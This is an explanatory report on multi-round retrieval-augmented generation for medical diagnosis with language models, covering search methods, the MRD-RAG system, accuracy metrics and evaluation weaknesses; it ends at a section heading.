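# Multi-round retrieval for medical diagnosis with language models: methods, accuracy, failures and safety testing

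## Retrieval, diagnosis and the two meanings of a round

Multi-round retrieval for medical diagnosis uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, together with software that searches a collection of medical texts. The software searches more than once and gives the model what it finds each time before the model settles on a diagnosis. Some systems repeat the search while they work on a single written case. Others hold a conversation with a patient and search again after each reply. Developers call both designs "multi-round", which can be confusing because the two can fix different problems.

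In this report, the knowledge base is the collection of texts, and a passage is a piece of text that a search returns from it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the general technique of giving a model passages along with a question.

### What a language model knows without looking anything up

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. As a by-product, the parameters come to store facts. When a user asks what causes low blood sodium, the model generates a continuation that its parameters make likely, without consulting any document. For common medical facts, that continuation is usually right.

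Language models often recall less common facts inaccurately. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked almost 9,000 of the results. Accuracy rose with the size of the model and the amount of published work on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models in the main analysis. This suggests that models are probably less accurate on rare diseases, because less has been published about them.

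A model that fails to recall a fact may still have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model had stored (it could complete the original text) from what it could produce when asked in other ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Recall was worst for rare facts and reversed questions. Neither study tested diagnosis, but diagnosis resembles a reversed question, because textbooks list symptoms under each disease, while a diagnosis starts from the symptoms. A retrieved passage might therefore help a model even when it has already stored the passage's contents.

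A model's medical knowledge can also become outdated. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusion, and found that eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 gave the outdated answer 32–41% of the time. These percentages prove little by themselves, because there were only three possible answers and random guessing would give the outdated one a third of the time. There is stronger evidence from a larger set of questions, where scores were lower for more recent reviews. Older reviews also appeared more often in one model's openly available training text, having had longer to spread across the web.

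In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions that set a current clinical guideline recommendation against the one it replaced. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15%. It chose the superseded one about five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined, which suggests it was recalling old knowledge rather than guessing. Accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff, so the cutoff is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

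A model's answers are also hard to check. It can supply references on request, but it generates them the same way it generates the rest of its text. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with citations. Across the usual citation styles, between 45% and 83% of the references matched an article in PubMed, and roughly half of the matching articles failed to support the claim attached to them. These figures are rough, because a small model judged support from titles and abstracts, and it agrees with human labels on this kind of question only about three-quarters of the time. Even so, the error rates are far too high for a clinician to trust a citation without checking it.

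### Single-pass retrieval, step by step

RAG puts relevant text in front of the model at the moment it answers. The simplest version, single-pass retrieval, searches once per case:

1. The developer splits the knowledge base into passages, for instance one paragraph or one disease entry each.
2. An embedding model, usually a much smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The vector is the passage's embedding, and the system computes it once and stores it.
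3. When a case comes in, the embedding model turns the query into a vector too. The query may be the whole case, the patient's own words or a question that the language model has written.
4. The system scores every passage by how close its vector lies to the query's vector, and sorts them.
5. The system copies the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k) into the prompt, next to the question, and the language model writes its answer.

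The usual score in step 4 is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a query vector q and a passage vector d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q · d is the inner product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results) and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Take a toy case with two numbers per vector: a query (1, 2), passage A at (2, 4) and passage B at (6, 3). Passage A points in exactly the same direction as the query and scores 1. Passage B scores 12/15, or 0.8, so A ranks first. The raw inner product would reverse the order, with 12 for B against 10 for A, because B is the longer vector. If the developer first scales all vectors to length one, the two scores agree.

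This procedure is standard in medicine. In *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 RAG studies and found that embedding search was the most common method, used in 33, typically with cosine similarity. In *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the same encode, compare and prompt procedure in most of the text-based diagnostic studies they reviewed.

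A passage can resemble the query, and so rank highly, without being correct or applying to the patient. The model sees only the top-k passages, so it can miss a relevant one that ranks just below the cutoff. Even when it has the right passage, it may not stick to it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with web search and found that about 30% of its individual statements were not supported by the sources it cited. Retrieval makes it possible to check an answer against its sources, but a person still has to do the checking.

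*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method's name and original design. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages, ranked them by inner product, and trained the query encoder and the text generator together. Most current medical systems skip the joint training and paste passages into the prompt of an already trained model. They still separate knowledge in the model's parameters from knowledge in a searchable index, which a developer can replace without retraining anything.

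### Diagnosis as a list under revision

Clinicians are rarely given all the findings at once, as they would be in an exam question. They usually work from a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings so far. Each new symptom, examination or test result changes the ranking, and clinicians use the list to decide what to find out next. Similarly, one prompt in *MeDxAgent* (2026), a system of cooperating diagnostic models, instructs a model to ask the one question that best separates the current top three diagnoses.

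An invented patient, a 44-year-old woman, starts with the message "I've been tired for weeks and I keep getting dizzy." She has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail and the body runs short of cortisol and loses salt. Her message is nearly useless as a search query because fatigue and dizziness also appear in the entries for anaemia, an underactive thyroid, depression, inner-ear disorders and the side effects of dozens of drugs. With k set to 5, a search that works as designed may well leave the entry for Addison's disease out of the prompt, because nothing in the query points to the adrenal glands.

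Users' first messages often leave out details the chatbot needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public written medical scenarios and had them consult a chatbot as if the problem were their own. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The sample is small, but people without medical training often don't know which details matter, which would explain the omissions.

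Researchers also build tests in which the model starts with too little information to make a diagnosis. *ATPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to ask questions, includes an example that begins with little more than the fact that an eight-month-old boy has recurrent infections. The candidate answers include HIV and inherited enzyme deficiencies that weaken the immune system. The model has to ask questions because the opening line doesn't contain enough detail to tell them apart.

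In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) made 32 models request patient data item by item in 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The share of the available data that a model obtained was the strongest predictor of its overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.69. They conclude that the models' main weakness is in seeking information rather than in medical knowledge. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since a stronger model might both request more data and interpret it better. If they are right, giving a model more medical text addresses the smaller problem, unless the text also leads it to ask better questions.

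### Search rounds and dialogue rounds

A search round is one cycle of writing queries, retrieving passages and reading them, with no new information from the patient. A dialogue round is one exchange in which the patient speaks and the system replies. A system can run several search rounds inside one dialogue round, or none.

Suppose the software runs three search rounds using only the woman's opening sentence. After the first round, the model might use the retrieved passages to write a narrower query, such as "hormonal causes of fatigue with dizziness on standing". The detail about standing is a guess, because she never mentioned it. This query could well retrieve the entry for Addison's disease. Patients with the disease often lose weight, crave salt and develop darker skin in the creases of the palms, and their blood tests tend to show low sodium. More searches could add to this general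 knowledge, but they could not establish whether this woman's palms have darkened, because no textbook contains that information.

A dialogue round can add facts about the patient. The system asks whether her skin has changed colour or her appetite for salty food has grown, and she answers that people keep remarking on her tan and that she has lost six kilos. These answers change the differential directly and also make the next search query far better. A clinic has to run the blood tests that would confirm the diagnosis, but their results also enter the system as new findings.

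When a case is incomplete, repeated searches can make a wrong guess look better supported without adding any information about the patient. If the model guesses that the patient has an underactive thyroid and searches for that, the passages it retrieves will be about underactive thyroids, and many will mention fatigue. The prompt then contains a lot of text that agrees with the guess. The risk is smaller with a complete written case, because the findings that contradict a wrong guess are already in the prompt. i-MedRAG, a system that searches repeatedly on one case, works with complete written cases.

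*MRD-RAG* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that retrieves during a conversation, makes the same distinction. It counts several retrievals for one complex question as single-round dialogue. In the benchmark by Braitsch and colleagues, however, a "round" is a stage of the patient's illness, and a model can make many requests within it. A reader needs to check what happens in a round before comparing numbers across papers.

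Medical systems that retrieve during a conversation go back at least to *MedDM* (2023), which retrieved clinical guidance as a decision tree. If the dialogue had not yet shown which branch to follow, for example because the patient had not said whether they had chest pain, the model asked and used the answer to continue down the tree. Research on medical software agents has since grown quickly. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counted 557 studies up to July 2026, most of which tested their systems on public benchmarks, past records or simulated settings.

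### The ladder of comparisons

A system with retrieval may diagnose a case correctly even if retrieval did not help. In one test set, the original model of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably using knowledge stored in its parameters. Measuring what retrieval contributes requires running the same case without it. Four set-ups allow this comparison to be made step by step.

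| Set-up | What the model works from | Possible reasons for a gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The case and the model's parameters | Starting point |
| Single-pass retrieval | The same, plus the top-k passages from one search | The passages supplied or prompted useful knowledge |
| Several search rounds | The same case, plus passages from repeated searches | Later searches found better passages, or the extra processing helped |
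| Retrieval over dialogue rounds | New findings from the patient, plus passages from new searches | The findings, the searches, or both |

The simplest comparison is the no-retrieval baseline, in which the same model answers the same case with the same settings but without the retrieved passages. This baseline is easy to omit, but it is important because retrieval sometimes lowers accuracy, as Guan and colleagues found with some search tools.

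Several search rounds also give the model more chances to reason. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering, without retrieval, recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A fair baseline therefore needs a similar allowance of reasoning. Otherwise, a gain from longer reasoning will look like a gain from more searching.

Conversation makes the comparison harder still. If a system that talks to the woman finds her Addison's disease and a single-pass system misses it, the difference may be due entirely to the question about her skin, which a good model might have asked without retrieving anything. The proper comparison is with the same model holding a conversation without retrieval. But the two conversations diverge once a retrieved passage changes one question, and the two versions then diagnose from different findings. An evaluator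 can accept this and compare the final diagnoses, which measures the whole effect of retrieval, including better questions. Or the evaluator can fix the findings in advance, as *ROUNDS* (2026) does in a study of how models respond to outside advice, and give every version the same facts in the same order. That isolates how well the model interprets what it is told but doesn't test its choice of questions.

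## Preparing the medical knowledge and matching it to a patient's words

A system with retrieval can use only the texts that its search finds in its knowledge base. Before any patient arrives, the developer has to choose the texts, keep them current and make sure that searches based on patients' own words can find them.

### Choosing the texts

The most useful text for diagnosis describes a disease's signs and symptoms, the tests that confirm it and the other diseases that resemble it. Medical publications vary a lot in how much of this they contain.

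| Type of text | What it offers for diagnosis | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | Full descriptions of diseases, including signs and tests | New editions are years apart |
| Clinical guidelines | Agreed diagnostic criteria and test thresholds | Societies revise them every few years, and countries differ |
| Journal abstracts | Recent findings, including on rare diseases | Old abstracts stay in the index beside newer ones that contradict them |
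| Case reports | Real patients, often with rare or unusual illnesses | Descriptions of patients age slowly, but the tests and treatments in them do not |
| Disease encyclopedias | One entry per disease | Editors update the website while the system's copy stays the same |
| Knowledge graphs | Explicit links between diseases, symptoms and tests | The links need rebuilding when the source texts change |

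Guidelines carry the most authority, but much of their content covers what to do after diagnosis. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, notes that guidelines usually include decision trees for treatment. A guideline on Addison's disease, for example, is most useful to a clinician who already suspects the disease.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as "Addison's disease – causes – low blood sodium". *MedRAG* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used one to help a model distinguish diseases with similar symptoms. Chen and colleagues decided against using existing graphs for MRD-RAG because most had little detail on diagnosis and the software that extracts links from text can misidentify diseases. The same group has also produced its own graph. On their project page, Sun, Chen and colleagues describe 876 diseases joined by 37,201 links, together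 with 1,908 medical records meant to connect patients' language with that of textbooks.

Systems can also search the records of past patients. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Doctor-Like Reasoning* that medical RAG systems neglect what clinicians learn from similar cases, and their system searches patient cases alongside medical texts. A hospital that does this has to protect those patients' privacy.

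### Keeping the texts current

Replacing a guideline in an index is easy, but someone has to notice that a new one exists. A study of rare immune disorders by Arzehgar, Varasteh Yazdi and colleagues (2026), *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, used the 2022 edition of the international classification, although its reference list includes the 2024 update. Reference works such as UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice reduce this burden because their editors add new evidence continuously. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) contrasts them with guidelines, which can become outdated between revisions. It also warns that diagnostic thresholds differ between countries and that models trained mostly on American text may default to American ones. A clinic outside the United States therefore needs to include local guidance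 in its knowledge base and check that the model follows it.

How a developer splits the texts can make updating harder. *SentryLine* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for cancer care, criticises earlier guideline systems for splitting documents into fixed-length passages and treating each document as a static snapshot. A passage cut from the middle of a page can lose the heading that shows which patients it applies to. Storing the heading, date, edition and country with every passage lets the search exclude text that no longer applies.

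Keeping the old edition alongside the new one and letting the model sort out the difference may be unsafe. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested something close to this with 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations, of which 177 concerned diagnosis. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. A language model graded the answers, but two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers from a smaller model also found a large gap between recognising a change and applying it.

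Deleting old editions would probably fix only a small part of this. That smaller model, Qwen3-4B, failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of its answers, but only 5.9% retained outdated content. It more often left out details or conditions, such as which patients the new advice covered. The study didn't test models on the new text alone, so the benefit of deleting the old text is unknown. Deletion is still sensible because an old edition takes up space in the top-k that a current passage could use.

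### When the disease is missing

A plain top-k search returns k passages even if none of them is right. If the knowledge base has no entry for Addison's disease, the 44-year-old woman's message will still bring up five other diseases, and nothing in the ranking will show that the correct one is missing. Asking her more questions may not help, because once she mentions her tan, the search could shift to haemochromatosis, an iron storage disorder that also causes tiredness and darker skin. The model may still suggest Addison's disease without support from the search, despite being given five passages about other diseases.

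CMB-Clin is a public set of 74 complex Chinese clinical cases, each with a different disease. The knowledge base of MRD-RAG covers 66 of these diseases, so no improvement to the search could have retrieved the right entry in the other eight cases. Developers can look for such gaps in advance by checking the diagnoses in a clinic's past records against the list of entries. A minimum similarity score, below which the system reports that it found nothing, might also help, but it wouldn't catch cases like the haemochromatosis one, where the wrong entry is a good match.

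### The disease trees of MRD-RAG

Chen and colleagues took 746 entries on diseases in modern medicine and 130 on syndromes in traditional Chinese medicine from two online medical encyclopedias. The entries varied in length and layout because different editors had written them, and they contained a lot of material unrelated to diagnosis. The researchers could use the headings on each page to sort the material.

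Their software turns each page into a tree, with the headings as branches and the text under them as leaves. It then searches the headings for words on a fixed list, such as "symptoms", "diagnosis" and "medical examination". It keeps each matching branch and everything below it, and leaves the rest, such as treatment, out of the index. Finally, it joins the kept text into one description per disease and computes a single embedding for it.

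With this layout, the top five results are always five different diseases, which gives the model a rough differential to work from. With fixed-length passages, all five could come from the same long article. But the layout relies on headings, so if an editor described the main symptom under "Overview" and that heading is not on the list, the index will not include the symptom.

### Indexing a disease by an invented patient

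The descriptions still use the language of an encyclopedia. The woman says she gets dizzy when she stands up, whereas a textbook might call this orthostatic hypotension. An embedding model can often match a lay term with its technical equivalent, but the texts also differ in content. An encyclopedia entry covers causes, mechanisms and laboratory values, while a patient mentions two or three complaints and perhaps some irrelevant details.

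To narrow the gap, Chen and colleagues had a language model read each description and write the medical history of an imaginary patient with that disease. They embedded each history and built a second index from the embeddings. The search finds the invented histories closest to a real query and looks up their diseases. It then gives the diagnostic model the original encyclopedia text for those diseases, so the invented details never enter the prompt.

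This requires the developer to generate one patient history per disease in advance. But each history describes only one version of the disease, probably a typical one, so a patient with unusual symptoms may match it poorly. An obvious extension would be to write several histories per disease, covering different ages and stages of illness.

### Measuring whether the search finds the disease

Researchers usually score this kind of search with two measures. Hits@k is the share of cases in which the correct entry appears among the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also rewards placing it near the top:

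MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

where N is the number of cases and r is the rank of the correct entry in each case. An absent entry contributes zero. Suppose the correct entries for four patients come first, fourth, nowhere and second. Their reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, so the MRR is 1.75/4, or 0.4375. Two of the four are in the top three, so Hits@3 is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues compared the two indexes on four sets of cases, using the patient's first utterance as the query. A language model played the patient. A search counted as a hit only if a retrieved entry's name matched the name of the patient's disease. Each cell below gives the result for the encyclopedia descriptions, then the result for the invented histories.

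| Test set | Cases | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@3 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Cases (generated, modern medicine) | 609 | 0.169 → 0.440 | 0.094 → 0.322 | 0.177 → 0.481 | 0.312 → 0.686 |
| CMB-Clin (independent, modern medicine) | 74 | 0.084 → 0.254 | 0.027 → 0.135 | 0.068 → 0.338 | 0.203 → 0.432 |
| TCM-Cases (generated, traditional Chinese) | 130 | 0.472 → 0.694 | 0.308 → 0.585 | 0.569 → 0.754 | 0.792 → 0.908 |
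| TCM-SD-100 (independent, traditional Chinese) | 100 | 0.111 → 0.090 | 0.040 → 0.020 | 0.120 → 0.060 | 0.250 → 0.240 |

The large gains on the generated cases are weak evidence because GPT-4o-mini wrote those cases from the same encyclopedia entries as the invented histories. The test therefore compares model-written patients that share a source and are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble real people.

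CMB-Clin is a fairer test, and the invented histories helped there too. The number of cases with the correct disease in the top ten rose from 15 to 32 out of 74. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because matching by name counts an alias or a broader category of the same disease as a miss. On TCM-SD-100 the histories did not help, and the top-three results were worse, though by only six cases. The method seems promising for modern medicine, but a developer would need to test it again on each new knowledge base.

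Even with the better index, the correct entry is usually missing from the prompt after the patient's first utterance. MRD-RAG gives its model the top five diseases, so its success rate on CMB-Clin must lie between the Hits@3 of 0.338 and the Hits@10 of 0.432. This is a good reason to continue the conversation and search again, as MRD-RAG does. But Chen and colleagues did not measure retrieval in later rounds, so their paper doesn't show whether the correct disease moves up the ranking as the patient says more, which is what someone building a multi-round system would most want to know.

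### Writing a better query

The other way to close the gap is to change the query. MRD-RAG changes it only slightly. It joins everything the patient has said and leaves out the system's own replies, because an early wrong guess in those replies could cause the search to retrieve unrelated diseases.

RagPULSE, a system for questions about medicines, uses a language model to reduce the dialogue to a few search keywords. *Tool Calling* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 300 questions, each ending a longer conversation, with a database of 42,764 medicines. Searching with the whole dialogue ranked the right medicine first in 18.3% of cases, compared with 28.3% for searching with only the last question. Keywords from a small language model raised this to 53.0%, and training the model to write search queries raised it to 63.7%.

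Keywords are harder to use for diagnosis than for questions about a medicine, because people can usually name the medicine but can't name an undiagnosed disease. A model that shortens the conversation might also drop an important detail, such as a new craving for salty food, because it sounds trivial.

Arzehgar and colleagues matched clinical features instead of whole texts. They used the records of 169 patients at a hospital in Mashhad, Iran, who had inborn errors of immunity, a group of more than 500 rare genetic disorders. The models had to assign each patient to one of ten classes of disorder, and genetic tests had established the correct class. A language model extracted features such as infections, symptoms and laboratory results from both the patient's record and the passages, and the search compared the two sets of features. A further step discarded uninformative passages and summarised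 the others.

The researchers scored the results with weighted F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct with the share of the class's patients that it finds. The weighted average counts larger classes more. With both steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from about 43% without retrieval to 67%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 37% to 61%. DeepSeek-R1, tested without laboratory results, rose from 41% to 67%, but its gain was not statistically significant.

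These are large improvements, and they fit the idea that retrieval helps most with rare diseases. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best of five search strategies compared on the same 169 records. They also don't show how much the feature matching contributed by itself. The records were very different from a patient's own words, since clinicians had already extracted the key findings and put them into standard medical terms. A conversational system would have to do that work itself and could make mistakes.

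### Steering away from look-alike diseases

A query can also specify what the search should avoid. In *Contrastive Hypothesis Retrieval*, the method that Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, propose, a language model writes two short texts before the search. One, H⁺, describes the likely answer. The other, H⁻, describes the most plausible wrong answer. The system then scores each passage d:

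S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ · sim(d, H⁻)

Here sim is cosine similarity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose H⁺ describes Addison's disease, H⁻ describes an underactive thyroid and λ is 1. A general passage about fatigue might have a similarity of 0.70 to H⁺ and 0.65 to H⁻, for a score of 0.05. A passage about darkening skin and low sodium might have similarities of 0.60 and 0.20, for a score of 0.40. An ordinary search with H⁺ would rank the fatigue passage first, but the contrastive score ranks it below the passage that separates the two diseases.

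Kim and colleagues searched about 5.8 million passages from journal abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and an online clinical reference. They tested the method on three sets of questions. MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, is the closest of the three to diagnosis. The method raised accuracy on MedQA compared with searching with the original question, from 36.1% to 51.5% for Llama-3-8B, from 39.7% to 49.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.0% to 53.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

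When H⁺ and H⁻ are too similar, the subtraction can also remove the useful part of the query. The researchers attribute about 23% of the method's failures to this problem, and they address it by reducing λ as the similarity between the two texts increases. In the simplest version, a similarity of 0.9 cuts λ to a tenth of its full value. The best version raised Llama-3-8B's average over the three sets from 55.0% to 59.8%, although its MedQA score rose by less than two points.

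It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better searching. The model that wrote H⁺ and H⁻, Qwen2.5-72B, is many times larger than the models that answered, and it was given the answer options. If it had already worked out the answer, the search would mostly have fetched passages that gave a weaker model the same conclusion. The main comparison also lacks a no-retrieval baseline. With the original question as the query, Llama-3-8B scored only 41.8% on a set of yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of these gains are measured from a very low starting point.

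The same paper also compared search tools. Llama-3-8B averaged 55.3% across all query types and question sets with BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and 47.0% with MedCPT, an embedding model trained on searches of the medical literature. A specialist embedding model is therefore not always the better choice, and BM25 is easy to try.

Kim and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, which include the facts of the case and a short list of possible answers, while a patient's opening message includes neither. If the model attributed the woman's tiredness and dizziness to an underactive thyroid and chose Addison's disease as the look-alike to avoid, the formula would lower the ranking of the entry for Addison's, the correct diagnosis. In a conversation, it would be safer to use this kind of query only after the patient's answers have narrowed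 the differential.

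## Retrieving again after each answer from the patient

When a patient's opening message is too vague to search with, the most direct solution is to ask a question and search again with the answer included. MRD-RAG is a fairly simple system that does this. Chen and colleagues built it without training any model, so a developer could reproduce it with an off-the-shelf language model, an embedding model and an index of disease descriptions.

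### How MRD-RAG runs a conversation

MRD-RAG has three parts. A retriever searches the knowledge base, an "analyzer" compares the diseases that the search returns, and a "doctor" writes the reply to the patient. The analyzer and the doctor are the same language model with different prompts. Each time the patient sends a message, the system goes through these steps:

1. The language model judges whether the message warrants a new search. If it adds nothing useful for diagnosis, the doctor replies straight away, which saves the cost of steps 2 to 4.
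2. The software joins all the patient's messages so far into one query, without the system's own replies.
3. The retriever finds the five diseases whose index entries best match the query and fetches their diagnostic descriptions.
4. The analyzer reads the descriptions and the conversation. It writes notes on how the five diseases resemble each other and differ, how well each one fits the patient, and what to ask next.
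5. The doctor reads the conversation and the notes, then either asks a question or gives a diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues separated steps 4 and 5 because five disease descriptions can be very long, and a model may struggle to process them while also writing a reply. The comparison in step 4 matters because diseases that match the same query tend to share symptoms. If the candidates for the tired, dizzy woman include Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid, a question about darker skin could distinguish them, while another question about tiredness would help little.

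The query in step 2 leaves out the system's replies, which keeps its wrong guesses out of the search but also removes its questions. If the system asks the woman whether her skin has become darker and she answers "Yes, a bit", the query gains only those three words, because the question reaches the analyzer but not the retriever. Denials are also a problem, because "I haven't had a fever" mentions fever and may bring up diseases that cause one. A developer could have the language model turn each exchange into a short statement, such as "skin has become darker", and keep denied symptoms out of the query. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

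### The insulinoma case

The paper's main example is a 45-year-old man with an insulinoma, a rare tumour of the pancreas that causes hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) by releasing too much insulin. He begins by saying that for six months he has often had symptoms of hypoglycaemia, including palpitations, irritability, hunger, sweating and trembling. The search returns several candidates, including insulinoma and the destruction of the pancreas's insulin-producing cells, which causes diabetes.

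The analyzer's notes show that blood sugar is low in one of these diseases and high in the other. They suggest asking about blood sugar and insulin tests. The doctor asks about these and about the man's age, sex, diet, exercise and medicines. The man replies that his fasting blood sugar is often below 2.5 mmol/L, that his insulin is raised and that he takes no medicines. Insulin should fall when blood sugar is low, so this combination strongly suggests an insulinoma. After a second search, the doctor names insulinoma as a possible diagnosis and recommends tests to confirm it.

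The system reached the right answer, but the second search did little to help. Its results included both insulinoma and "functional β-cell tumor of the pancreas". β-cells make insulin, and a functional tumour releases its hormone, so these are two names for practically the same disease. The analyzer still wrote a separate profile for each and recommended tests to confirm or rule out the second. The near-synonym also took up one of the five places in the results, which a different disease could have filled. Developers can reduce this problem by mapping every entry to a standard disease code and merging duplicates before they build the index.

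The man might instead be taking insulin, perhaps without admitting it. A blood test for C-peptide, which the body releases along with its own insulin, helps to distinguish the two explanations. The retrieved text on β-cell tumours listed this test, but the reply left it out and recommended measuring blood sugar and insulin, which the man had just reported.

The case was also easy. Insulinoma was already among the candidates after the first message, so the example doesn't show a later search finding a disease that an earlier one had missed. The decisive finding came from a question about blood tests, which a good model might have asked without retrieval, and few real patients could report their insulin level from memory.

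In the paper's other example, the retrieved text may have changed the patient's findings. A man had a cough, and the system had to choose between syndromes in traditional Chinese medicine, where the tongue and pulse are important signs. He described his tongue coating as white and his pulse as fairly tight. The system's reply referred to his "white greasy tongue coating and wiry, tight pulse". "Greasy" and "wiry" appear in the retrieved entry for the syndrome that the system then diagnosed, but not in anything he said. Translation from Chinese could explain some of the difference. If it doesn't, the system was treating a textbook description as evidence about the patient.

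The analyzer had also flagged that the man had not mentioned some typical symptoms of this syndrome, such as heavy phlegm, and that the diagnosis needed confirmation. The doctor gave the diagnosis anyway, although the three-round dialogue limit allowed another question.

### How much the scores improved

Chen and colleagues tested MRD-RAG's diagnoses on the same four case sets used to test its search, 913 cases in all. They used four base models: Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o-mini and Baichuan-M1-14B, a model trained for medicine. Each conversation lasted at most three rounds. GPT-4o-mini also played the patient, with instructions not to name the disease or reveal too much at once.

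GPT-4o-mini also graded the results. It received the patient's record and the conversations from each method, in random order, and scored each method's diagnostic accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers compared MRD-RAG with the same model talking to the patient without retrieval, and with a version that used retrieved text only in the first round. Every version could ask questions, so conversation alone does not explain the gain.

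MRD-RAG's mean score was 0.47 points higher than without retrieval and 0.30 points higher than with first-round retrieval. The paper reports these gains as improvements of 9.4% and 6%, calculated by dividing them by the maximum score of five. The percentages don't measure how many more patients were diagnosed correctly, and the paper doesn't report the number of correct diagnoses.

The two gains are also averages over MRD-RAG's two indexes, the encyclopedia descriptions and the invented histories. The gains over no retrieval were about 0.61 with the invented histories and 0.33 with the descriptions, and the gains over first-round retrieval were about 0.45 and 0.16. Chen and colleagues do not state which index the first-round version used. If it used the descriptions, 0.16 is the better estimate of what searching again contributes, and the rest of the 0.45 comes from a better index. With the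 descriptions, Qwen2-72B scored slightly lower on average when it searched repeatedly (3.45) than with first-round retrieval (3.52).

Averaging the published scores over the four models shows how much the result depends on the cases:

| Case set | No retrieval | First round only | MRD-RAG, descriptions | MRD-RAG, invented histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMB-Clin (independent) | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
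| TCM-SD-100 (independent) | 3.07 | 3.01 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| MM-Cases (generated) | 2.81 | 2.96 | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| TCM-Cases (generated) | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.96 | 4.31 |

The gain over no retrieval is 0.47 overall, but about 0.76 on the generated sets and 0.18 on the independent ones. The generated cases favour retrieval because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the same encyclopedia entries that the system searches. In the insulinoma case, for example, the man's record, his first message and the analyzer's summary of the retrieved entry all list palpitations, irritability, hunger, sweating and trembling, in that order. Doctors screened the generated cases for records that did not fit the disease, so a record copied closely from the encyclopedia would pass.

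GPT-4o-mini therefore wrote most of the cases, played every patient, graded every conversation and was one of the systems under test. Its grading did not obviously favour its own answers, since it gave itself a lower average score without retrieval than either Qwen2 model. A more likely problem is that it may have given higher scores to answers that used the same wording as the patient records it had written.

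On TCM-SD-100, retrieval made almost no difference on average. Qwen2-72B's score fell from 3.26 without retrieval to 3.09 with the invented histories, which had also failed to improve the search on this set. A drop of 0.17 over 100 cases could be chance, but the scores show no sign of a benefit for that model. The best evidence for MRD-RAG comes from CMB-Clin, where all four models improved by between 0.38 and 0.62 points with the invented histories.

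The results with Baichuan-M1 provide some evidence that searching more than once helps. First-round retrieval lowered the model's score on three of the four sets, while MRD-RAG raised it on all four, with either index. Passages retrieved from a vague opening message may have misled the model, and later searches may have corrected this. But MRD-RAG also adds an analysis step, which the researchers did not test without retrieved text, so some of the improvement may come from considering the alternatives before replying.

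The paper also reports word-overlap scores, which measure how much of the wording in the patient's record appears in the conversation. On CMB-Clin, one of these scores, BLEU-1, averaged 1.99 points higher than without retrieval. About nine-tenths of that gain came from Baichuan-M1, and the scores of the two Qwen2 models barely changed. Word-overlap scores add little evidence about diagnostic accuracy, since a system can make the right diagnosis in different words.

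### What the doctors preferred

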